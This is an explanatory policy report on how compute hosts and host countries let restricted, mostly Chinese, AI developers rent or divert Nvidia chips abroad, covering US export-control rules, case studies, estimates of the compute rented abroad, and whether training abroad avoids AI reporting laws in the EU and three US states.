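# Compute Hosts and Countries That Help AI Developers Evade Export Controls or Reporting Duties

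## What is a compute host, and what counts as evasion?

A compute host is a firm that gives others the use of AI chips in a data centre. It may own the chips, operate them for an owner or resell access to them. Hosting matters to export control because the United States restricts who may receive its most advanced chips, and a host's customer can use a chip without receiving it. The developers at issue are mostly Chinese. They need a US licence to receive such chips because they or their ultimate parent companies are headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo ("restricted developers" from here on). Hosting also matters to laws that require developers or hosts to report large training runs to an authority, because a developer may be able to train somewhere that has no such law.

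In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. INF Tech used the chips over a network, so none crossed a restricted border. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) recounts the case and calls such rentals "perfectly legal" under US law as of May 2026. Six months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued a rule aimed at this practice.

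Using chips over a network in this way is remote access. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new rule does not define the term, but it usually means that the customer gets computing power without receiving any hardware, software or technology. Diversion, by contrast, means physically moving chips to a user or country without authorisation.

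### The layers of hosting

Several businesses can stand between a chip and the person using it. Pilz and Heim (2023) estimate in *Compute at Scale* that in about 60% of data centres, the hardware's user also owns the building. The other 40% are "colocation" sites, where a specialist company supplies the building, power, cooling and security, and other firms bring their own machines. Whoever owns the machines can use them or rent them out, and a customer who rents them can rent them out again. One company sometimes does all of this, but the work can also be split among five.

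| Layer | What it does | What it can ordinarily see | What it ordinarily cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Supplies space, power, cooling and guards | Its tenant, and the power the tenant draws | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Chip owner | Buys chips and leases them out | The seller and the lessee | The lessee's customers, unless the lease obliges the lessee to name them |
| Operator | Runs the machines and allots them to customers | Account details, chips and hours used, network traffic | Customers' code and data, and the real owner behind an account |
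| Reseller | Buys capacity and sells it on | Its own customer's account and payments | Often the measurements taken on the machines |
| Final customer | Runs the training or the finished model | Its own code, data, owners and purpose | How the host obtained its chips |

Operators can observe their machines better than anyone else can. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed commercial providers and read their privacy policies to find out what they collect. Operators already hold names, billing addresses and IP addresses, but customers can fake much of that. They also hold billing records of which chips a customer had and for how long, which the customer can hardly alter. A customer can disguise its network traffic or its pattern of chip use, though this probably slows its computing somewhat. Cloud services are designed so that operators can't see customers'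 code or training data. Operators therefore tend to know much more about how much computing an account has used than about who is behind it.

Tan writes that providers generally say they do not monitor workloads, though they have the technical means to do so. This is consistent with Heim and colleagues' findings if "monitor" means watching measurements about a job rather than reading the job itself.

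A reseller makes it harder to tell which customer is behind heavy compute use. The operator sees heavy use by the reseller's account, while the reseller knows its customer's name but may have no readings from the machines. Someone has to combine this information, and neither firm has much commercial reason to do it.

The building owner sees the least, but it can see how much power the site draws. Pilz and Heim estimate that a 20-megawatt site could hold about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that 750 of them would draw roughly one megawatt. Power draw is a rough measure of capacity, but it doesn't indicate a customer's nationality. A company that only leases out space is not a compute host as this report uses the term, but it may hold useful evidence. Heim and colleagues' term, "compute provider", is broader in that it includes firms such as Meta that mainly supply themselves, so that a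 developer cannot escape scrutiny by calling its use internal.

A host does not have to be a famous cloud company. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed the six largest public cloud providers in October 2023 for five types of Nvidia chip. In Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand they found only the V100, a model from 2017. The survey left out private clusters and smaller providers, so newer chips may already have been there. Watching only the six largest providers would have given a poor idea of where Chinese developers could rent compute.

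### Export controls and reporting duties

Export controls apply to goods and to the people who use them. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still apply after a chip leaves the United States. They cover the first export, a later shipment from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") and a handover within one country (a "transfer"). An Indonesian company that holds Nvidia chips can therefore have duties under US law even if it has never done business in the United States. These rules are a poor fit for renting out computing time, because the host ships nothing.

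A licence is government permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy, which may be a "presumption of denial" (the applicant should expect a refusal) or "case-by-case review" (the outcome is open). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Licences can also carry conditions. For those same chips, the text in the Federal Register requires the recipient to prevent unauthorised remote access by running rigorous know-your-customer checks (who the customers are, who owns them, what they use the service for). According to Tan, BIS also had the authority to put conditions on remote access into licences for foreign data centres, but historically did not use it.

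Whether a supplier needs a licence can depend on the chip's destination, its use or the parties involved. A destination-based control applies to chips going to a particular country. Under such a control on Malaysia, a Malaysian hospital's order needs a licence. An end-use control depends on what somebody will do with the chip, or for whom, wherever it is, and it usually applies only if the supplier knows of that use. It can apply in Norway, for example, if the supplier knows that the data centre there will give a large amount of computing power to a Chinese developer. The government can also name individual foreign parties, as it does on the Entity List. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote access rule, contains both a destination-based control and an end-use control.

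Unlike export controls, which restrict the supply of goods, reporting duties require disclosure of information, and they can apply to models, developers or hosts. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, included all three kinds. According to Heim and colleagues, it required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' existence and location. A proposed rule under the order would have required US hosts to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs by them. A developer can violate such a duty by not reporting, even if no chips move.

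A state can inspect a data centre on its own soil and penalise the operator. But as Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out, laws aimed at computing abroad are hard to enforce, and other states may contest them.

### Evasion, avoidance and unwitting service

Evasion means breaking a rule, often by concealment. Avoidance means arranging matters so that the rule does not apply. A host provides unwitting service when it serves a barred customer without knowing it or having good reason to know. The three are easily confused in public argument. For example, when BIS (2026) announced the remote access rule, it said that nobody should be able to "circumvent" existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and "circumvent" covers both evasion and avoidance. Four imaginary hosts illustrate the differences.

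A host may know that its customer is a restricted developer, but list a local shell company as the customer in its books and show those books to its chip supplier. If the supplier needed a licence to ship chips for the developer's use, this is evasion and the host is a party to it. Any dispute would mostly be about proof.

A host that rents openly to a Chinese firm is harder to classify. Suppose a host in Indonesia did so in 2025, under a contract with the customer's real name on it. BIS had earlier advised that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", as quoted by WilmerHale. On that advice, the customer was lawfully avoiding the chip controls and the host was doing ordinary business. But in October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau.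 National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports, with astonishment, that BIS now reads those words as having covered rentals all along.

The wording allows that reading, since a chip installed in Indonesia to serve a Shanghai company is in some sense there for that company. But BIS's own conduct counts against it. As WilmerHale observes, BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The remote access rule also describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the control was not already in force. Open rentals before November 2026 therefore seem better described as avoidance than evasion. After that date, whether they count as evasion depends on how much computing power the host supplies, what it is for, and whether the host has a licence.

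A front company can also deceive a host by presenting genuine registration papers from a third country, paying on time and concealing its Chinese parent. In that case, only the customer is evading. Tan mentions shell companies, masked IP addresses and splitting one training run across several sites as ways to do this, and an honest host could miss all of them. But "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a host cannot protect itself by declining to look. The remote access rule puts similar pressure on chip suppliers. If a data centre will not say enough about its customers, the supplier has a red flag to resolve before it ships, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, saying the supplier is presumed to know of a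 prohibited use.

The last case is a host that breaks no law at home because its country has no relevant law. If its chips fall under the EAR, it may still be in breach of US law, and its own government may see no reason to care. For reporting duties, what counts as evasion depends on how the duty is written. A developer that trains abroad without reporting is evading a duty that applies wherever it trains, but merely avoiding one that covers only domestic data centres.

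People who agree on these labels can still disagree about whether the conduct should be allowed. Supporters of US controls think it is inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip but allow the rental of its computing power, and they see lawful avoidance as a gap to close. Nvidia argues that broad access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Host countries stand to lose revenue if the gap is closed, and Tan expects them to object to American authority over infrastructure in their territory.

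### Hosts, countries and two ways to identify them

A host can enable evasion by hiding a customer or deliberately not finding out who the customer is. A country can enable it by having no law that makes hosts keep customer records, by never checking that hosts follow such a law, or by refusing inspections. US officials need the local government's cooperation to carry out "end-use checks", which are visits to confirm that goods are at the location listed in the paperwork and are used for the stated purpose. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* reported in 2022 that the United States might tighten controls on companies whose governments prevented such checks.

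BIS now says it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" of the remote access rule. The word "tolerate" is imprecise. It fits a government that knows of a concealed Chinese customer and protects the host, but it is a much poorer fit for a government that never agreed to enforce American export law, or one with too few inspectors. The strength of a country's laws also doesn't determine whether a host there is honest.

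A government that wants to restrict risky hosts must decide how to identify them. A functional test identifies a host by what it does, such as how much computing power it provides and to whom. A country list is a published list of countries that face extra restrictions, whatever the individual host does. Tan also describes Tencent's $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips at a Japanese provider. A country list that omits Japan would miss that host. A functional test could cover it, but only if someone finds out who the customer is and how much computing power it uses. A supplier can apply a country list with little more than a delivery address and the buyer's nationality.

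### Measuring computing power

A functional test based on quantity needs a unit. BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. This counts as two operations, so the TPP formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. The remote access rule sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s. Dividing 12 million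 by 15,800 gives 759.

TPP measures capacity and takes no account of time. The size of a training run is a total, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on real numbers):

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10^26 operations. But at a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP per second per chip, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26.

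The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same host. If we count INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells as H100s, which understates them because Blackwell is newer and faster, their aggregate TPP is about 36 million, three times the threshold in the remote access rule. Over a year at 34% utilisation they would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the old executive order's reporting threshold. Tan judges that 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. "Orders of magnitude" looks too strong for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and is right only if frontier runs are now much larger than that.

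## How do restricted AI developers get computing power from hosts abroad?

INF Tech, which rents 2,300 chips in Indonesia, is a small customer in this market. Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, also rent abroad. Some Chinese developers rent openly from a foreign host. Others go through a subsidiary or a new local company, or have another party build and finance a data centre with them as its one big customer. In fraudulent arrangements, the data centre is only an address on the shipping papers, and the chips go on to China. Renting chips abroad was mostly lawful until November 2026, but diverting them to China was always unlawful.

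### Open rental from a foreign host

In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large language models in Singapore, Malaysia and other countries. Jacobs recounts in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that the newspaper's sources were unnamed people with direct knowledge of the work. They described a steady shift abroad since April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The two companies typically sign long leases with non-Chinese operators, who own and legally control the machines. The chips come from families such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. One data centre executive in Singapore called the arrangement "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want the best hardware while staying within US rules.

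It is less clear how much of the training happens abroad. Jacobs writes that "portions" of the large training runs took place offshore, while Tan thinks the two companies relied primarily on Southeast Asian data centres for their most advanced models. Neither gives a chip count for either company. Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, though some may not have obtained it.

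These rentals were lawful at the time, at least according to the advice BIS had published. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that remote access was something "we were consistently concerned about". In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales by country. According to Jacobs, it would also have made leasing restricted chips to Chinese customers a violation. In May 2025, before the rule's main restrictions had taken effect, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

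It did issue guidance the same month, which Mint describes as a warning that US companies must take steps to stop customers from using American chips to train Chinese models. After that, a host could hardly claim that the US government was indifferent to the business, but the guidance did not ban renting.

### Subsidiaries and new local companies

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives holding 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. They loaded the data onto about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, which their employer had rented at a Malaysian data centre. They later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output).

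The engineers made the journey mainly to save time, since sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. They had already spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program because they knew large changes would be difficult once they had left China. If each server held eight chips, as Nvidia's standard ones do, the company had about 2,400 chips, roughly as many as INF Tech.

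The developer had begun using the same data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors were auditing the users of their chips more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

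The rental itself was probably lawful, though Mint calls the matter "opaque" because several intermediaries usually stand between Nvidia and the Chinese user. A Chinese company and its Singapore subsidiary would both have needed a licence to buy the chips, but on BIS's advice at the time, neither needed one to rent computing time. The new Malaysian company therefore didn't affect the right to rent, but it could change how the customer looked to a supplier's auditor. If someone used it to mislead a supplier into shipping more chips, that could be evasion, but Mint reports no false statement to a supplier.

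The evidence for this case is fairly good, because the reporters spoke to people involved in the planning and saw a corporate registry document. But they did not name the developer or the data centre, so there is no public reply from either to compare with the account. The US Commerce Department and Malaysia's trade ministry did not respond to the reporters' questions.

### Hosts built around one customer

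A host can also start up or expand to serve a Chinese developer. In January 2025 Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office (a firm that manages a wealthy family's money), put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. According to Mint, the fund's manager secured customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data centre.

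Much larger hosts depend on a single tenant. DayOne runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor and gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with "a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* takes this to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That is a reasonable guess, but we can't infer from the revenue share how much of the capacity the tenant uses for training.

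Another Singapore company, Aolani Cloud, planned to buy Nvidia chips to provide computing power to ByteDance. Citing one person familiar with the matter, Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that bankers began to reassess the financing once the new US rule came out. An Aolani spokesman said the company was working to remain compliant. A month earlier, Aolani (2026) had announced non-binding letters of intent for 500 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia, on top of about 80 megawatts already committed. The announcement mentions demand from "global hyperscalers and AI-native companies" but does not name ByteDance.

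The money can also come from China. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* cites an analysis by the French bank Natixis of a syndicated loan to ByteDance for data centres in Southeast Asia. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64% of the total.

Before November 2026, whether such a project was lawful depended largely on who acquired the chips. Chinese companies need a licence even for chips at their own sites abroad. A US House of Representatives disclosure in November 2026 showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for licences for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. According to ChinaTalk, BIS returned every application without action. A foreign host could buy chips without that obstacle and lease them to the same companies.

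The claim that renting was always lawful is weakest when a host has already signed up a Chinese customer and orders chips to fill the contract. The October 2023 bar on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China fits that case quite naturally. It does not obviously cover a host that buys chips for general use and later rents some of them to a Chinese firm. A host that ordered chips for a Chinese customer in reliance on BIS's earlier advice still had a good argument that it was acting lawfully, though a weaker one than a host with many customers.

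Even a large American host could struggle to sustain this business. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia to Tencent for five years, but ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled the lease in early November 2026, after US officials expressed concern and before BIS released its rule.

### Data centres as a nominal destination

A data centre is a convenient false destination for chips because it has an ordinary reason to order thousands of them. Telling the supplier that the chips will stay in Malaysia and then sending them to China without a licence is called diversion, and it was illegal under US law well before the remote access rule. The Chinese user then runs the hardware at home instead of getting computing power from a host abroad.

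In one of the clearer cases, Singapore accused three buyers in February 2025 of giving a false final destination for Nvidia servers worth millions of dollars, according to Mint. The accusation concerns what the buyers declared and doesn't establish that a working data centre served as cover. US authorities are also criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that some suspect of helping to divert chips.

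The total amount of smuggled computing power is hard to estimate because successful smugglers leave few records. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or were missing by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one.) Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI gives a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is wide enough to support quite different views of how well the chip controls have worked.

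China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Isabel Juniewicz in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, but countries' trade records often disagree for other reasons, such as differences in how they treat goods in transit. The gap therefore supports the other evidence but could not prove much alone.

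### Moonshot in Thailand and Europe

The public evidence doesn't show whether Moonshot rented chips lawfully or benefited from diversion. In July 2026 the White House alleged that Moonshot had gained access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a facility in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. "Access" could mean that the facility bought its chips honestly and rented them out, which would have been lawful according to BIS's earlier advice, or that somebody obtained the chips by hiding that they were for Moonshot, which would probably have been evasion.

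China's embassy called the claims "entirely unfounded", according to Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*. The embassy was also responding to a charge that Moonshot had copied capabilities from American models by training on their output, so it is hard to tell whether it was denying that Moonshot used the Thai chips or only that Moonshot did anything wrong. Heffernan's brief summary is also weak evidence of the denial's exact terms. The allegation remains unproven without the number of chips, the dates of use and the host's contract.

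In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, posted findings on X. Business Standard, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that he concluded DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk describes the finding as a "fingerprint" in six models. If DePue is right, the developers had access to Blackwells, but the fingerprint doesn't show where the chips were. ChinaTalk notes that the developers could only have rented or smuggled them. Both are plausible, since industry insiders told Hindustan Times that China has also built several large clusters at home with smuggled hardware.

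CNBC reported that by November Moonshot was also in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot mainly wanted them for inference (running finished models for users), but it also asked about capacity for training. These were only talks about a lease, so there was no completed rental whose legality could be judged. Even if we count each Blackwell chip as one H100, 8,000 of them exceed the remote access rule's current computing power threshold more than tenfold, so a host would need to consider a US licence before signing.

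### Why hosts accept the business

Hosts accept Chinese customers mainly because they need tenants and Chinese companies have been the biggest available. The Financial Times found that Chinese technology groups were the largest clients of data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. One Singapore-based group told the newspaper that outside the United States it is "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients".

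An empty data centre is expensive, especially if the owner borrowed to build it. The Business Times cites a cost model from American Compute, a data centre firm, in which the owner of a cluster of Nvidia's B200 chips, paid for mostly with debt, must rent it out about 80% of the time to cover the monthly costs. Banks and other lenders have provided $48 billion in syndicated loans for Southeast Asian data centres since 2023, so this is a common position. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, which is attractive to an owner with a loan to repay.

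Chinese customers may also accept worse terms than others. One source told CNBC of a proposal that Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. It isn't clear whether this meant a higher price or only a larger deposit. Either would compensate a host for the risk that the US government ends the contract early.

Investors knew about that risk, and some hurried because of it. Ooi said the fund had convinced him to "move fast before the rules tighten up". Other hosts took the customer who was ready. In early 2025, a Beijing technology firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. Hosts can make such deals without having a view on US policy or wanting to defeat it.

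### Why developers rent chips abroad

China doesn't make enough advanced chips. Tom's Hardware puts the expected supply of Chinese AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, against demand of well over 5 million. Huawei accounts for 1.6 million of that supply, and about 1 million of the chips supplied come from factories overseas. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through clouds"), Epoch AI attributes the limit on production mainly to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

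Counting chips understates China's shortage, because Chinese chips are less powerful. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares total computing power instead. It finds that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, it would produce only about 4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei would not have a chip to match Nvidia's H200 before the end of 2027. The Council's article argues for keeping US export controls and the Institute for Progress has called for tighter ones, and a weak Chinese industry makes such controls look more effective. Still, the estimates fit the behaviour of Chinese developers, who would have little reason to fly hard drives to Malaysia if they had enough good chips at home.

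Nvidia's chips also come with mature software tools that many engineers already know, and Jacobs writes that this reduces the work of spreading a training run over thousands of chips. Large Chinese companies have increasingly used domestic chips for inference while keeping Nvidia's for training. Hindustan Times reports that the leading laboratories still rely on Nvidia, especially in the early, intensive stage of training. Moonshot's interest in European inference capacity suggests that this division is not strict and that the shortage extends to serving users.

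American and Chinese restrictions have both made it difficult to import Nvidia's chips into China. After President Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China, Beijing blocked the chips at the border to protect its own industry, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer that rents computing power in Malaysia therefore avoids a Chinese restriction as well as an American one. Smuggled hardware is available but costly. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in the autumn of 2026.

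Developers could also have rented inside the United States, where the law allowed it. Tan thinks most preferred third countries because Washington has more legal and practical power to gather intelligence at home. This is plausible, but the preference is hard to measure because there is little public information about how much Chinese firms rent from American data centres.

Some developers need foreign hosts more than others. Jacobs reports that DeepSeek bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans and could train at home, and that it has since worked closely with Huawei. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, according to Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, whom Lin quotes in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Lin also quotes a person familiar with Moonshot, who said that without any overseas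 computing, the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

### How much of China's computing power is abroad?

The most widely quoted estimates come from the Institute for Progress. It estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, out of a total of 4.6 million available to China, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by ServerNews. The institute expects remote access to reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The totals include rentals, Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips.

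Those figures work out at 22% in 2026 and 32% in 2027. The Business Times reports that Natixis gives 23% and 32%, from the same institute. Business Standard, following Nikkei Asia, gives "a quarter" and "one-third". "A quarter" is a generous rounding, and "between a fifth and a quarter" would be closer. The 2027 figure appears to be based on the assumption that Chinese companies could keep renting, which the remote access rule has since put in doubt.

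In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that remote access made up more than a third of China's computing power. That November, it used a new model and lowered its estimate to roughly a fifth.

| Estimate | Rented abroad (H100-equivalents) | China's total (H100-equivalents) | Share rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, for 2026, via ServerNews | 1.0 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
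| Institute for Progress, for end of 2027, via ServerNews | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 1 million (implied) | 2.8 million | More than a third |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 6 million (implied) | About a fifth |

The April total comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and the two implied figures come from multiplying or dividing by the stated shares. By these figures, ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing power hardly changed between April and November. The rented share fell because the estimated total roughly doubled, perhaps partly because of real growth and partly because of the new method. In April, ChinaTalk was confident of its total only to within a factor of ten, and it named remote access and smuggling as the two largest sources of uncertainty. The agreement on about 1 million H100-equivalents is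 somewhat reassuring, but the estimates may well rely on the same few public sources.

The national share also understates how useful the rented chips are. Developers need large clusters to train their most advanced models, and rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. When ChinaTalk counts only computing power suitable for such training, the share from rentals rises from a fifth to a third. A ban on renting would therefore hurt a developer that cares mainly about its next flagship model more than the overall share suggests.

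Most of the capacity that analysts can see is in very few places. Epoch AI tracks large sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. By ChinaTalk's count, these sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold roughly 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Johor's share of all Chinese rentals is likely smaller, because small clusters like the one in the hard-drive case are much easier to miss, and Natixis, citing the Institute for Progress, says that Southeast Asia as a whole hosts about two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand.

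Natixis also estimates that 32% of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through its owner or tenant. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand and about 15% in Singapore. If every tenant Natixis could not identify were Chinese, the regional figure would be 63%. These percentages cover all kinds of data centre work, and a Chinese-owned building may contain no AI chips, so they are a better guide to how much business the host countries could lose than to how much AI training Chinese companies do there.

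## Can a developer avoid reporting duties by choosing where it trains?

Chinese developers have gone abroad mainly to get chips. A developer of any nationality might also train abroad to avoid reporting a large run to a government. Whether that works depends on what triggers the reporting duty, which can be selling the model in a particular market, the developer's headquarters or size, or the host's location. A developer that moves only the training run escapes just the duties that depend on the host's location.

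Four laws require developers of the most advanced models to report to an authority or publish information about those models. These duties mostly don't depend on the host's location.

| Law | Threshold | Start date | What brings a developer under the law | Effect of training abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | Placing the model on the EU market | None, if the model is still offered in the EU |
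| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | January 2026 | Training a model above the threshold | None, on the wording |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | January 2027 | A model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Ends the duty only if no other link to New York remains |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Training a model above the threshold | None for most duties |

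None of these laws uses the location of a developer's headquarters as a test, though it matters a great deal in US export control. The three state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of about $500 million or more.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and the model's provider must notify the European Commission. *Article 2* covers anyone who places such a model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A Shanghai company that trains in Johor and sells in Paris therefore has the same duty as a company that does everything in Paris. The duty also applies to models given away, because the Act covers supply "for payment or free of charge".

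The duty to report can begin before training ends. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider has two weeks to report from when the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". A recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU AI Act says this is because developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can tell early on whether a run will meet the threshold. The threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute, according to PPC Land's report on the Commission's guidelines, so changing hosts halfway doesn't reset the count.

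Providers must notify the European Commission "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models", according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A developer might argue that it has no duties until release because the Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, but that is hard to reconcile with a notification deadline that can fall during training. However, a developer with no plans to offer its model in Europe has a good case that it need not notify anyone, wherever it trains.

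The rules are less clear for models that a company keeps for its own use. A recital in the EU AI Act exempts some purely internal uses, but not those of models with systemic risk, which "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that a model in internal use usually counts as placed on the market because the developer has built it into a larger system. This argument is reasonable for a company operating in Europe, but it seems much weaker for one that trains and uses its model entirely outside the EU.

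The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and restrict or withdraw it from the market. *Article 101* also lets it fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can still designate the model once it finds out. A fine might be hard to collect from a company with no European assets, but the Commission could still stop the company from selling in Europe.

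### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and sets up a channel for reporting serious safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Moving a training run from California to Malaysia doesn't seem to change any of this. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that, unlike California, New York limited its law to models with a connection to the state.

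California's broader wording may be easier to challenge in court. The dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine, bars US states from unduly burdening commerce beyond their borders. MultiState thinks New York's limit could help protect its law from such a challenge.

New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes it. The location of the training run can matter under this law only if it is the model's only link to the state. A company that trains elsewhere but has customers in New York still deploys its model there. A company whose engineers design the model in Manhattan arguably still develops it there in part, even if all the chips are in Indonesia. A foreign developer with no staff, computers or users in New York has no duty under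 the law.

The governor signed Illinois's law, the newest of the three, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version that may differ in detail from the signed one, defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations. The definition doesn't specify where the training must happen. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by doing part of the work elsewhere.

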